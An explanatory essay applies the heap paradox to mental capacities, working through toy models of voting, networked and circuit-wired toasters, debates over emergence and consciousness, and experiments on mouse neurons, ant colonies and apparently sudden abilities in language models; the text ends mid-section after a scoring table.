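# How many simple units make a mind? The heap paradox applied to mental capacities

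## The room of toasters and the argument from one more unit

The question of how many simple parts make a mind is a new version of an old puzzle about heaps of wheat, with toasters in place of the grains. One toaster is not smart, and adding one more toaster to a room that is not smart never seems to make it smart. But if a room with enough toasters is smart, it must have become smart somewhere between the first toaster and the last, even though no single addition seems to have made it so.

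This informal thought experiment matters because brains raise the same problem. A brain contains billions of neurons, no neuron is smart, and one neuron more or less seems to make no difference, yet people are smart. A reader who finds the supposition about the full room silly still has to explain how this is possible. A *capacity* is something a system can do that a test could measure, such as recognising a pattern. A *unit* is one of the simple parts that lack the capacity, such as a toaster, a neuron, an ant, or a weight in an artificial neural network. An *aggregate* is any collection of units, whether or not they interact.

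### The argument, upward and downward

A *sorites argument* reaches a plainly false conclusion through a series of steps, each too small to matter. The name comes from *soros*, Greek for "heap". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), scholars usually credit the first formulation to Eubulides, a philosopher of the Megarian school in the fourth century BC. According to an older edition of the entry, however, nobody knows whether he invented the puzzle or what he wanted it for, though Sceptic philosophers later used it against the Stoics' claims to knowledge.

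In the toaster version, "n toasters are smart" means that the aggregate of n toasters is smart, taken as a whole. The upward argument adds units:

1. One toaster is not smart.
2. For every number n, if n toasters are not smart, then n + 1 toasters are not smart. (Tolerance premise)
3. Therefore, no number of toasters is smart.

The downward argument removes them:

1. One million toasters are smart.
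2. For every number n, if n + 1 toasters are smart, then n toasters are smart. (Tolerance premise)
3. Therefore, one toaster is smart.

The *tolerance premise* is the claim that adding or removing one unit never changes whether the aggregate has the capacity. In the 1970s, the philosopher Crispin Wright introduced the word "tolerance" for this feature of vague terms. The two wordings above are logically equivalent, so both arguments use the same premise. Each wording excludes only the case in which n toasters are not smart and n + 1 toasters are.

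Three statements cannot all be true: one toaster is not smart, a room of one million is smart, and one toaster more or less never makes the difference. Adding toasters one at a time to the first leads to the conclusion that the room of one million is not smart, while removing them one at a time from the room leads to the conclusion that a single toaster is smart. Any two of these statements imply that the third is false.

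The claim that a single toaster is smart is hard to take seriously. Denying that any number of toasters could be smart seems easier to accept, but the same argument applied to neurons implies that no brain is smart either. *Heaps, bald things, and tall things*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame, gives a similar argument about pain. A temperature of 70 degrees is not painful, and a rise of one ten-thousandth of a degree never turns a painless temperature into a painful one, so no temperature is painful. A philosopher might accept that there are no heaps, but it is harder to accept that heat is never painful.

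That leaves the tolerance premise, which philosophers who write on the paradox most often reject, though they disagree about how. The difficulty is that if a million toasters are smart and one is not, there must be a smallest number of toasters that is smart, because any non-empty collection of whole numbers has a smallest member. Call this number k + 1. Then k toasters are not smart, but adding one more makes them smart. This holds even if the room stops being smart as more toasters arrive. An exact number of this kind is a *sharp cut-off*. Galen, the physician who retold the puzzle in the second century as a string of questions about wheat, wrote that he knew of "nothing worse and more absurd" than the idea that one grain settles whether there is a heap.

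Rejecting mathematical induction, the step from "every n" to "all numbers", does not block the argument, because the general premise can be replaced with 999,999 separate ones ("if 1 toaster is not smart, 2 are not", "if 2 are not, 3 are not", and so on), applied in turn. Nor does it help to object that "if" implies a real connection between a room of n toasters and a room of n + 1. According to the older Stanford entry, some Stoic presentations avoided that implication by stating each premise as a bare denial: it is not the case both that n toasters are not smart and that n + 1 are. The premise then claims so little that it is hard to find anything to object to.

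A sorites argument needs a series ordered along a dimension that determines whether the word applies, as height does for "tall". The number of grains largely determines whether there is a heap, but the number of toasters determines very little about whether there is a mind, since the same million could be boxed in a warehouse or wired together. The series makes sense only if each new toaster is connected to the others by the same rule.

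The tolerance premise combines two claims. The first is that adding one unit only slightly changes what the aggregate does. The second is that a slight change in what it does cannot change whether it counts as smart. The first claim is trivial for wheat, because each grain adds only a grain's worth of wheat. For machines it depends on the wiring and could be false, because a new unit might connect two separate halves of a network. Someone can therefore reject the tolerance premise for a particular room of toasters on engineering grounds, without holding any view about vague words.

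### Why stupid parts do not make a stupid whole

People often reach the upward conclusion by a separate, shorter argument. No toaster is smart, so a room full of toasters is not smart. This inference is invalid, and logicians call the error the fallacy of composition. For example, a sack of wheat can weigh a kilogram even though no single grain does.

The sack shows how the two arguments differ. "Weighs at least a kilogram" is an exact description, and some grain takes the sack past that mark as it fills, so nobody is tempted by the tolerance premise. The step from parts to whole still fails, for a reason unrelated to vagueness. The reasoning in the sorites argument looks flawless and suspicion falls on a premise, whereas the argument from parts to whole has a true premise but faulty reasoning, so exposing the mistake in one doesn't fix the other.

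Some properties do pass from parts to whole. If every toaster in the room contains metal, the collection contains metal. Whether the inference works depends on the property. What a system can do depends on how its parts act on one another, which a description of each part alone leaves out, so the fact that no part is smart doesn't show that the whole isn't. The philosopher David Chalmers, in notes on emergence (the appearance of complex behaviour from simple rules), describes it as a phenomenon in which "something stupid buys you something smart". He also mentions a feeling that simple principles should have simple consequences. That feeling probably accounts for much of the fallacy's appeal, but it is a poor guide to large systems. Rejecting the inference removes a bad reason for thinking that the room is not smart, but it gives no reason for thinking that the room is smart, since plenty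 of large collections of simple things do nothing of interest.

The reverse error is to argue from the whole to the parts, concluding that because the room is smart, some toaster in it must be smart. The downward sorites argument reaches nearly the same conclusion by small steps, but the two arguments are as distinct as their upward counterparts.

### Four questions in one room

Much of the puzzlement about the toasters comes from asking several questions at once. One is what the units do jointly, which mathematics and measurement can answer. Given the wiring and the number of toasters, one can calculate or record how often the room gets a question right, and the resulting percentage is not vague.

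Whether a room with a given score is "smart" depends on what the word means. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example of narrow ability, because it outperforms humans at chess but cannot apply its abilities to any unrelated problem. Two people can agree on every game Deep Blue played and still disagree about whether it is smart, because one requires breadth and the other does not. More games would not settle this, but a decision about what "smart" means would. People can make that decision for a particular purpose, for instance by setting a pass mark on a test.

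Having a capacity does not by itself imply *consciousness*, or experience. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. There is something it is like to taste burnt toast, and presumably nothing it is like to be a toaster. A test measures what a system does, which leaves open whether the system feels anything. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, asks whether every system with the right functional organisation (roughly, the right pattern of causes and effects among its parts) would be conscious. His examples, which he takes from John Searle and Ned Block, are a system made of beer cans and string and a large group of people with walkie-talkies. He tries to weaken what he considers the best argument that every such system would be conscious. If he succeeds, a room of toasters could pass every test anyone devised and it would still be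 an open question whether it had experiences.

A system might also have experience without much mental capacity. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory ties consciousness to the way a system's parts form an integrated whole. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson restates his objection that, under this theory, a simple circuit for decoding an error-correcting code would be far more conscious than a human being if it were large enough. He means this as a reason to doubt the theory. Nobody in the dispute credits the circuit with general intelligence, so the dispute would make no sense if "conscious" were another word for "smart".

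The heap paradox arises for experience as well as for capacities. Pólya and Tarnay (1999), in *Sorites paradox and conscious experience*, raised it against Gerard O'Brien and Jonathan Opie's theory, which holds that computational units add up to consciousness only if there are enough of them. One can then ask whether one fewer would have been enough. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the same question can be asked about nearly every ordinary word, and people still use "tall" and "bald" without harm. It has force only if experience, unlike baldness, has to be either plainly there or plainly absent, and that is disputed.

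The remaining question is which thing has the capacity or the experience. This question is easy to miss, as descriptions of the geth, networked machines in the *Mass Effect* video games, illustrate. The games' background text, reproduced on the Mass Effect Wiki, says that a geth alone has only rudimentary animal instincts, and that each individual's apparent intelligence improves as more of them gather. Another passage instead describes the geth as a single entity in many bodies, which would make them parts of one mind rather than individuals who become cleverer in company. The question is sharper for real brains. In *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism*, Cutter argues that if people are wholly physical, as physicalism holds, then certain parts of a person's body are conscious too. His candidates include all of the brain except one neuron. In *When Counting Conscious Subjects,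 the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) challenge the assumption that there is always a definite whole number of conscious subjects in a seminar room.

### An unknown boundary and a missing one

Suppose a few toasters are clearly not smart and a million clearly are, but competent speakers who know everything about a room of 475 still hesitate over whether it is smart. The room is then a *borderline case*, meaning that the word "smart" neither clearly applies to it nor clearly fails to apply. The speakers' hesitation could have two different explanations.

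Sometimes there is a fact and nobody knows it. A locked room either contains 475 toasters or it does not, whatever people outside the door believe. Some philosophers hold that every vague word works the same way, with a sharp cut-off that its users cannot discover. In other cases there is no fact, because nothing about the room or the meaning of "smart" settles whether the room is smart. This is called *indeterminacy*. Further study would remove ignorance, at least where the fact is discoverable. It would not remove indeterminacy, though people could still stipulate a boundary for their own use.

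A capacity with no sharp boundary and one whose boundary is unknown look alike to a speaker. Both produce hesitation and disagreement. Both also make the tolerance premise, that one more toaster never makes the difference, attractive, since nobody can point to a toaster that does. Failing to find a boundary therefore doesn't prove that none exists. This problem doesn't arise for a capacity with a stated pass mark. If "smart" means answering 95% of questions correctly, the rooms that qualify form a definite set, and anyone with enough patience can look for the smallest one.

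### A room with numbers in it

We can check claims about adding units against a concrete example, a set of n toasters. Each has a one-bit controller, which can output only yes or no and answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. That is slightly better than the 50% expected from a coin flip, but no toaster is smart in any reasonable sense. The toasters err independently, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by another. Each pair of toasters has a 1 in 100 chance of being linked. The links are set at random once and then stay fixed, and each carries one bit in either direction.

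The 60% determines how much information a single unit has about the right answer, and the 1 in 100 determines how much chance that information has to spread. Adding "one more toaster" is also a less uniform step than it sounds, because a toaster added to a room of ten will probably get no links, while one added to a room of a thousand will get about ten.

Sharing a room does not by itself combine the toasters' answers. Without signals, a hundred toasters give a hundred separate answers, each right 60% of the time, and no collective answer. A visitor could take the majority answer, which would be right more often than any one toaster's. But the visitor would then be doing the combining, and toasters plus a visitor are a different aggregate from toasters alone. Even for the geth, closeness helps because they form a network and share data.

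When the toasters are not linked and there is no visitor, the upward argument creates no paradox. One toaster is not smart, adding another never makes a difference, and it is true that no number of them is smart. The paradox arises only when the units can affect one another, because only then is there any reason to think a full room could be smart.

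## How adding units can produce a capacity

Toasters that affect one another can together do things that none of them does alone. They can combine their outputs, form a network that carries signals across the room, or form a circuit. Adding one more toaster has a different effect in each case, so the tolerance premise can hold for one arrangement and fail for another.

### Pooling answers

Suppose someone installs a counter, with a wire to every toaster, that reports whichever answer more than half of them give. If there are n toasters (an odd number, to avoid ties) and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

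P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for every k from (n + 1)/2 up to n.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k toasters from n, and each term is the probability that exactly k of them are right. With three toasters at 60%, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. This rises to about 75% with 11 toasters and 98% with 101.

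The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the general result in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it, the theorem assumes that voters err independently and all have the same probability of being right, which is above one half. The majority's accuracy then rises with the size of the group and approaches 100%, because the share of right answers in a large group settles close to each voter's probability of being right. If that probability is 60%, about 60% of the group will be right, which is a majority.

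Each added pair of toasters matters less than the pair before. A new pair can change the verdict only when the existing vote is decided by one vote and both new toasters vote with the minority, and such close votes become rarer as more toasters are added. The second and third toasters together add 4.8 percentage points, while the hundredth and hundred-and-first together add about 0.1. If the counter breaks ties by flipping a coin, even-numbered toasters add nothing.

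With a pass mark of 95%, a room of 66 toasters fails with 94.9% and a room of 67 passes with 95.2%. The sixty-seventh toaster adds only a quarter of a percentage point, but it makes the difference between failing and passing. Such a sharp cut-off isn't absurd here, because somebody chose the 95%, although Galen found the same kind of claim absurd about grains of wheat.

The theorem assumes that each toaster is right more than half the time. If each were right 50% of the time, a room of any size would also be right 50% of the time, and at 40% a room of 101 would be right about 2% of the time. Pooling therefore amplifies a slight ability that every toaster already has, but it cannot create one that they all lack. The toasters also need to be about equally good. If two toasters that guess at random join one that is right 60% of the time, the majority of the three is right only 55% of the time.

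Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that voters who never communicate can still share evidence, background assumptions or distracting conditions, which usually make them right or wrong together. Suppose that three quarters of the questions are straightforward, and each toaster gets those right 70% of the time. The other quarter are misleading, and each toaster gets those right only 30% of the time. A single toaster is still right 60% of the time overall, but adding more toasters helps much less than it would if their errors were independent.

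| Toasters | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared misleading questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 64% |
| 11 | 75% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |

A room of 101 toasters gets nearly every straightforward question right and nearly every misleading one wrong, and even a million toasters would score no more than 75%. In general, a very large group's accuracy equals the share of questions on which the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the share on which they favour neither answer. If the pass mark is 95%, no number of these toasters is smart, so the upward sorites argument reaches a true conclusion about this room. The problem would be hard to detect with only three toasters, where the two columns differ by less than one percentage point.

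Majority voting needs a part that can count the votes, which no single toaster can do, even though voting looks like the simplest way for a crowd to be cleverer than its members. In a room of 101 toasters, each has about one link on average, so no toaster can collect all the votes. A counter brought in from outside would belong to the aggregate, as the visitor did. The alternative is for some of the toasters to form a counter together.

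### Connecting the room

The links among the toasters form a random graph, in which every pair of points has the same chance of being linked. A *cluster* is a group of toasters that a signal can travel between, directly or through others. With n toasters, each has a 1 in 100 chance of a link with each of the other n − 1, so the mean number of links per toaster is c = (n − 1)/100, which reaches 1 when there are 101 toasters.

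Let S be the share of the room that belongs to the largest cluster. *Random Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2019) contains a short derivation of its size. A given toaster is outside the cluster only if it has no link to any member. For each other toaster, the chance that it is a member and has a link to the given one is S/100. The chance of avoiding all n − 1 of them is therefore (1 − S/100)^(n − 1), and this has to equal 1 − S. For large rooms the expression approaches exp(−cS), which gives

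S = 1 − exp(−cS).

S = 0 always satisfies this equation. When c is above 1, there is also a positive solution, which gives the size of the cluster.

| Toasters | Mean links per toaster (c) | Share in the largest cluster (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 151 | 1.5 | 0.58 |
| 201 | 2 | 0.80 |

These shares are exact only for infinitely large rooms. A real room of 51 toasters still has a largest cluster, but a small one.

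The change comes at one link per toaster because of how a signal spreads. A signal that starts at any toaster reaches c others on average, each of those passes it to about c more, and so on. If c is 0.5, the signal reaches two toasters on average, including the first, and then dies out. If c is above 1, each round tends to be larger than the last, and the spread may continue until the signal runs short of new toasters. The mathematician Joel Spencer, in *The Giant Component*, calls this shortage "ecological limitation". He also explains informally why there is only one giant cluster. Two would be unstable, because each new random link would have a substantial chance of joining them.

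Erdős and Rényi (1960), in *On the Evolution of Random Graphs*, founded the study of this process by adding links at random to a fixed set of points. Spencer reports a computer run with a million points. At 400,000 links, an average of 0.8 per point (c = 0.8, because each link has two ends), the largest cluster had 168 points. At 600,000 links (c = 1.2), it had 309,433 points, or 30.9% of the total. The equation for S predicts 31%.

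This is a *phase transition*, a large change in the whole over a small change in the number or connection of its parts. It is perfectly sharp only in the infinite limit, where rooms get ever larger and links ever rarer, so that c stays fixed while n grows. Even in that limit, only the start of the giant cluster's growth is sharp. The share of toasters in the cluster rises continuously from zero at c = 1, at first about twice as fast as c.

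*Multiscale genesis of a tiny giant for percolation on scale-free random graphs* (2021) notes that in large finite graphs the transition typically takes place over an interval, called the critical window, rather than at a single value. In terms of c, the width of the window is proportional to n^(−1/3), which is 0.01 for a million units and about 0.2 for a hundred toasters. The window for the toasters therefore extends at least from about 80 to about 120. According to Nachmias and Peres, in *Component sizes of the random graph outside the scaling window*, the size of the largest cluster is not concentrated around one value inside the window. Two rooms with 101 toasters and the same link probability could therefore have largest clusters of very different sizes.

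So no single number of toasters turns every such room into a network. But in a particular room, one added toaster can join two large clusters that were separate. Spencer gives a run with 100,000 points in which the two largest clusters had roughly 2,500 and 1,850 members when there were about 52,000 links. Another thousand or so links merged the five largest clusters, leaving one of about 9,000. Growth is smooth when averaged over many possible wirings, but in any one wiring it comes in steps, some of them large. Where the steps fall depends on the wiring and on the order in which links or toasters arrive.

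The transition also depends on which property one asks about. Erdős and Rényi had shown that a random graph becomes fully connected only when the mean number of links per point is near the natural logarithm of the number of points. For the toasters this happens at about 650, where the chance that the whole room forms one cluster is a little over one in three. At 1,000 toasters it is about 96%. Either 101 or 650 is a defensible answer to how many toasters make a network, depending on what the network is for.

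A giant cluster lets a signal from one side of the room reach the other, and a room without one can't combine information from most of its toasters. But a giant cluster alone is not the kind of capacity people mean when they call something smart. If the toasters only repeat the bits they receive, a room of a thousand will spread a signal efficiently but do nothing else.

### Arranging the same parts

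For a capacity that depends on arrangement, the toasters need a different controller. Suppose each controller now has two inputs and outputs "no" if both are "yes", and "yes" otherwise. Engineers call this a NAND gate. It makes no errors, but it follows one fixed rule and is no smarter than the old one.

Four of these toasters can detect whether two inputs differ, which a single one cannot do. Toaster A receives both inputs. Toaster B receives the first input and A's output, and toaster C receives the second input and A's output. Toaster D receives the outputs of B and C. If both inputs are "yes", A outputs "no", so B and C both output "yes", and D correctly outputs "no". The output is also correct for the other three combinations of inputs.

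The order of arrival makes this case very different from voting. Toaster A alone gives the right answer for three of the four possible combinations of inputs. Adding B and C makes no improvement, because neither of their outputs matches the right answer more often than A's does. Adding D makes the circuit right every time. Before D joined, an observer would have had good evidence that adding toasters was useless. D isn't special, since any of the four could have arrived last and completed the circuit.

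The tolerance premise is therefore false of this room on engineering grounds alone, since adding one unit takes the whole from mostly right to always right. Computers are a familiar example. A commenter on *Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, an essay on the website LessWrong, describes assembling computers that could not run Windows because one part was missing. The commenter adds that a faster processor doesn't help if it doesn't fit the socket.

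The number of units still matters, because no arrangement of three NAND gates can do what these four do. But the units must also be connected in the right way. Four toasters in a row, with each one's output going to both inputs of the next, flip a bit four times and return it unchanged. A standard design uses nine NAND gates to add one column of a binary sum, so 72 toasters can add two eight-digit binary numbers, although a random arrangement of them almost certainly could not.

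Almost all random graphs with more than one link per unit contain a giant cluster, in Erdős and Rényi's sense that the probability of containing one approaches 1 as the graphs grow. Above that threshold, it is enough to keep adding toasters. The adder is different, because the claim is only that some arrangement of 72 toasters can add. People who say that a large enough pile of simple parts will become intelligent are treating intelligence like the giant cluster. If it is more like the adder, something has to produce the arrangement, as development and learning do in a brain and training does in an artificial network.

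### What "emergence" explains

People often call capacities of this kind *emergent*. "More Is Different", a 1972 paper by the physicist Philip Anderson, argued for the autonomy of the sciences that deal with larger and more complex things, and its title is the best-known slogan for emergence. Reductionists such as the physicist Steven Weinberg opposed him. The underlying question is whether a whole's behaviour can be new if someone could deduce it from the parts.

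In *Less is Different* (2011), the philosopher of physics Butterfield argues that behaviour can be both emergent and reducible. He calls behaviour emergent if it is novel and robust compared with some other class of systems, such as the parts. By reduction he means deducing one theory from another, using definitions that connect their vocabularies. The two seem to conflict, because a valid deduction adds no new content. Butterfield's answer is to let the number of parts, or some similar quantity, go to infinity before making the deduction. The result can then be novel compared with every finite case. He also insists that the infinite limit is not physically real, and that a weaker but still vivid form of the behaviour appears in finite systems. *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (2011) applies both claims to phase transitions.

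The giant cluster seems to fit this account well. The equation for S follows from the link probability and some algebra, so everything about the cluster can be deduced, even though no single toaster contains a cluster. The onset is perfectly sharp only in the infinite limit, while in real rooms it is spread over the steep zone.

Philosophers usually draw the line between weak and strong emergence differently. For Mark Bedau, a weakly emergent property follows from the parts and their rules, but can be derived only by working through what the parts do, as a simulation does. The largest cluster in one particular room comes close to this, since finding it means tracing the links. Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if the truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from the truths about the lower level. He thinks consciousness is the one clear example. Pooling, connection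 and organisation are all deducible, so none is strongly emergent in his sense.

In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to treating "emergence" as an explanation in its own right. He argues that someone who learns that intelligence is emergent can make no new predictions about it, but feels as if they had learned something. As a test, he suggests deleting the word from a sentence, or replacing it with "magic", and seeing whether the sentence tells you any less. He accepts saying that something "emerges from" a specific model with working parts, as chemistry emerges from the interactions of atoms.

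*Reply to The Futility of Emergence* compares "emergent" with "recursive". Calling a sorting algorithm recursive doesn't tell anyone how to write it, but it narrows the search. Likewise, to call consciousness an emergent property of the brain is to claim that it arises from the interaction of neurons, and to predict that no neuron is conscious to any degree. This is a fair point, because some people do expect the parts to have a little of whatever the whole has. But as a commenter on the essay observed, the claim is then just that brains are conscious and neurons are not, which most people already believed. The commenter added that if emergence only means that the whole has a property its parts lack, weighing more than a kilogram is an emergent property of a brain.

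Another difficulty with this definition is that it requires the parts to lack the property completely. A voting toaster already has some accuracy, so the room's 98% accuracy doesn't count as emergent, although passing the 95% test does, because no single toaster passes. The circuit has the same problem. Toaster A cannot tell whether two inputs differ, but it gives the right answer in three cases out of four. Whether the capacity counts as emergent therefore depends on whether it is described as a score or as a pass, even though the wiring is the same.

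The argument continued in 2025 in the comments on *Is Emergence Magic?*, another defence of the word. One commenter had searched for examples of the usage Yudkowsky attacked and found an interview in which Steven Johnson, who wrote a popular book on emergence, called it "something magical". The commenter argued that the criticism of the old usage still applies even if the word is given a better definition. The defence's author replied that people should refine a vague concept instead of discarding it, and that Johnson was describing how the phenomenon seems. Others thought that Yudkowsky had picked weak opponents, or that separating weak from strong emergence would have avoided much of the trouble.

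Yudkowsky seems right about explanation, and his critics seem right that the word "emergent" can still classify things. For capacities, we can answer his objection by giving the model he asked for. The voting formula predicts that the sixty-seventh toaster takes the room's accuracy past 95%, and that shared errors would keep it from ever getting there. The equation for S predicts that about 58% of a room of 151 will belong to one cluster, though the share will vary a good deal in a room that small. The circuit comes with a complete list of inputs and outputs. Each model could be wrong about a real room, and none depends on the word "emergent".

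This doesn't yet explain human intelligence, because it doesn't show which arrangement of neurons recognises a face. "Organisation" can be as empty a word as "emergence" if people use it without describing the circuit.

### Why experience stays open

All three models start from what the toasters output and how they are linked, and end with what the room outputs or how far a signal can travel. No step in any of the models involves experience, so no conclusion about experience follows from them.

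In *On emergence and consciousness*, MoK (2025), a contributor to an online philosophy forum, tries to close the gap. MoK argues that there must be a reason why a system has one experience and not another, so some function must take the properties of the parts to the experience of the whole. That would make most conscious experience weakly emergent. Another contributor, Pierre-Normand, replied that the existence of such a function isn't enough to show this. Many people who believe in strong emergence accept that two physically identical brains would have identical experiences. This implies that there is a function from brain states to experiences, but not that anyone could derive the experiences from the brain states.

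Pierre-Normand's reply seems correct. A table listing every possible state of the room, with an experience or "none" beside each, would be a function in the mathematical sense, but it wouldn't explain any of its entries. A third contributor, RogueAI, raised the same worry about a microchip, asking whether one series of switching operations could produce the experience of seeing a sunset, a second the pain of a stubbed toe, and a third nothing at all. MoK answered that experiences correlate with processes in the brain, which is probably true but doesn't explain why any particular series would go with any particular experience.

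A derivation may still be possible. Butterfield's account of reduction allows definitions that connect terms for the whole with terms for the parts, and the deductions about the toasters use such definitions. To "add" is to output the sum, and a "cluster" is a set of toasters that signals can travel between. Hardly anyone would dispute either definition. A philosopher who holds that being in pain just is having a certain pattern of causes and effects can offer the same kind of definition, then deduce from the wiring whether the room is in pain. Chalmers would reject that definition, and so would anyone who thinks that a system of beer cans and string might have the pattern without being in pain. Adding more toasters, or explaining better how they work together, would not settle the disagreement, because both sides can accept every calculation about what the room does.

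## What has been measured as units are added

The formulas for voting and for linked clusters describe idealised rooms of toasters. Researchers have also varied the number of units in real systems: active neurons in a mouse's brain, ants in a colony, layers in an artificial network, and AI agents in a team. Each experiment starts with units or a training method that already work, and tests one narrow capacity. None starts from nothing and adds units one at a time until a mind appears. The results still bear on the tolerance premise, because they show how much a few more units change what the whole does.

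### Neurons that a mouse can detect

In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020) studied how few active neurons an animal can notice. They worked on the barrel cortex, the part of a mouse's brain that processes touch from the whiskers. The neurons carried one protein that makes them fire under laser light and another that glows when they are active, so the researchers could switch on chosen neurons and watch how those neurons and their neighbours responded.

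The mice first learned to lick a spout for sugar water whenever a flash of light activated the whole area. The researchers then dimmed the flash and later replaced it with a laser aimed at 200 chosen neurons. In the final test they targeted 200, 100, 75, 50, 25, 10 or 5 neurons in an unpredictable order, mixed with trials with no stimulation. On average fewer than half of the targeted neurons responded, so the researchers counted the neurons that became active instead of those targeted.

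Over 11 sessions with six mice, the chance of a lick rose along an S-shaped curve as more neurons became active. It was a tenth of the way up the curve with about 14 active neurons, halfway with about 22, and nine tenths of the way with about 37. Around the halfway point, each further neuron raised the chance by about five percentage points. These are small numbers for a region of about 400,000 neurons. The curve is steep, but there is no point on it at which detection switches on.

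The curves differed a good deal between sessions. When Dalgleish and colleagues fitted one curve to all the sessions together, its midpoint stayed at about 21 neurons, but each neuron near the midpoint added only about three percentage points. Averaging steep curves that rise in different places produces a shallower curve, so a gradual average can hide a much sharper change in each individual.

The number of neurons an animal needs for detection also depends partly on its training. In 19 mice, the rate at which they detected small groups of neurons rose from 17% in one session to 28% in the next. The mice improved about as much when researchers switched to different neurons as when they used the same ones. In an experiment by Ni and Maunsell, reviewed in *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks*, a few thousand practice trials lowered the smallest electric current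 monkeys could detect in their visual cortex from about 50 microamperes to 5.

The threshold also depends on how many times each neuron fires. An earlier study with less precise light stimulation had put it at about 60 neurons and 300 nerve impulses. Dalgleish and colleagues made each neuron fire about ten times, so their 14 neurons produced about 140 impulses. The neuron count therefore fell by a factor of about four and the impulse count by a factor of about two, and the experiment gives no reason to treat the neuron as the right unit to count.

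In 2008, Houweling and Brecht studied whether rats can report the stimulation of one cortical cell. According to Dalgleish and colleagues' summary of the single-cell experiments, strong stimulation of one neuron sometimes leads to a response, but many neurons have no effect, and the largest effects came mainly from fast-firing cells that probably inhibit others. Most of these experiments also stimulated a deeper layer, which carries the cortex's output. The effect of adding a neuron therefore depends on which neuron it is, which gives a reason to doubt the usual assumption in sorites arguments that neurons are interchangeable, like grains of wheat.

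These experiments measure what an existing mind can detect, not how many neurons make a mind. The 14 neurons supply a signal, but detecting it, remembering that licking brings sugar water, and moving the tongue all depend on the rest of the mouse's brain.

A lick does not show that the mouse experienced anything, because the mice had learned to lick for a reward and might do so without any feeling. Dalgleish and colleagues suggest that a few additional neurons would be enough to turn a signal that the brain processes unconsciously into one that the animal consciously perceives. Their data support this only if the mice licked because they consciously felt something.

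### Ants in small and large colonies

In an ant colony the units are whole animals, and a researcher can change how many there are. Gal and Kronauer (2022), in *The emergence of a collective sensory response threshold in ant colonies*, used clonal raider ants, which have no queen and reproduce asexually. This let them compare colonies of different sizes whose ants had the same genes and age. The ants nested on a floor at 26 °C. Every two hours the researchers heated the floor for 15 minutes, by a different amount each time. If it got hot enough, the colony left the nest in a column. Gal and Kronauer counted this as an evacuation when at least 90% of the ants were outside at once for at least 30 seconds.

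Ten colonies of 36 ants each had an evacuation threshold of 34.1 °C, with a 95% confidence interval from 33.3 to 34.8 °C. Among colonies of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 ants, three of each size, larger colonies had higher thresholds, so they stayed at temperatures that drove smaller ones out.

Neither of two simple theories of groups predicts this. If a colony pooled its members' estimates of the temperature, as the toasters pool their answers, a larger colony would judge the temperature more reliably but leave at the same temperature as a small one. If each extra ant instead gave the colony another chance to notice danger, a larger colony would leave sooner.

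Gal and Kronauer account for the result with a model in two stages. In the first, each ant responds to the heat by itself, according to its own threshold. In the second, excited ants excite the others and calm ants calm them, until nearly the whole colony is in one state or the other. Which state wins depends on whether the share of ants excited by the heat alone exceeds a critical share. If both influences grow with colony size in the same way, this critical share is the same for every colony, which contradicts the experiment. The model reproduces the result if the calming influence grows with the number of ants, N, while the exciting influence depends only on the proportion of ants that are excited. The critical share is then

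m = N × R / (P + N × R),

where R is the strength of the calming influence and P that of the exciting one. To see the effect, suppose that P is 50 times R. A colony of 10 then leaves if the heat excites more than 17% of its ants, a colony of 50 needs 50%, and a colony of 200 needs 80%. Exciting a larger share of the ants takes a hotter floor. A fifty-first ant raises the critical share only from 50% to about 50.5%, so the tolerance premise looks plausible for one ant even though 150 more ants change the colony's behaviour considerably.

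The two influences might differ in this way because an airborne chemical builds up as more ants release it, whereas an ant in a crowded nest can touch only so many neighbours at a time. Gal and Kronauer did not identify such a chemical, and they say further experiments are needed to isolate the mechanisms. The sample was also small, with three colonies of each size.

The threshold in this experiment is a temperature, and adding ants raises it. Evacuation doesn't begin at a particular number of ants, since colonies of ten also evacuate. A higher threshold doesn't make a colony cleverer, although Gal and Kronauer suggest that it might be useful if a large colony loses more by moving. The colony does gain a response that depends on its size, and no ant needs to count the others to produce it.

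Comparing a group's ability with that of its members requires giving both the same task, which nobody can do with a brain and a neuron. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap*, a survey of research on things that move themselves, points out that animals are easier to compare, because an ant carries small loads alone and large ones in a team. It recommends puzzles that researchers could give to both individuals and groups. Dreyer and colleagues used one in a PNAS study published around the turn of 2025, in which ants and people had to move an awkward load through narrow gaps, alone and in groups. The ants did better in larger groups, but the people did not. A person understands such a puzzle far better than an ant does, so the ability of the individual units does not determine whether adding more will help.

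### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scores

Training an artificial neural network adjusts numbers called weights, and engineers can build networks with almost any number of them. Language models, which are networks trained to predict text, generally improve smoothly as they grow. In 2022, however, Wei and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that some abilities appear abruptly at a particular scale. If so, models below a certain size would be unable to do a task, and models above that size would be able to do it.

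In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. If the examiner gives credit only when every step is right, the model's expected score is that probability raised to the tenth power, or to the hundredth power if the task has a hundred steps.

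| Accuracy on each step | All 10 steps right | All 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

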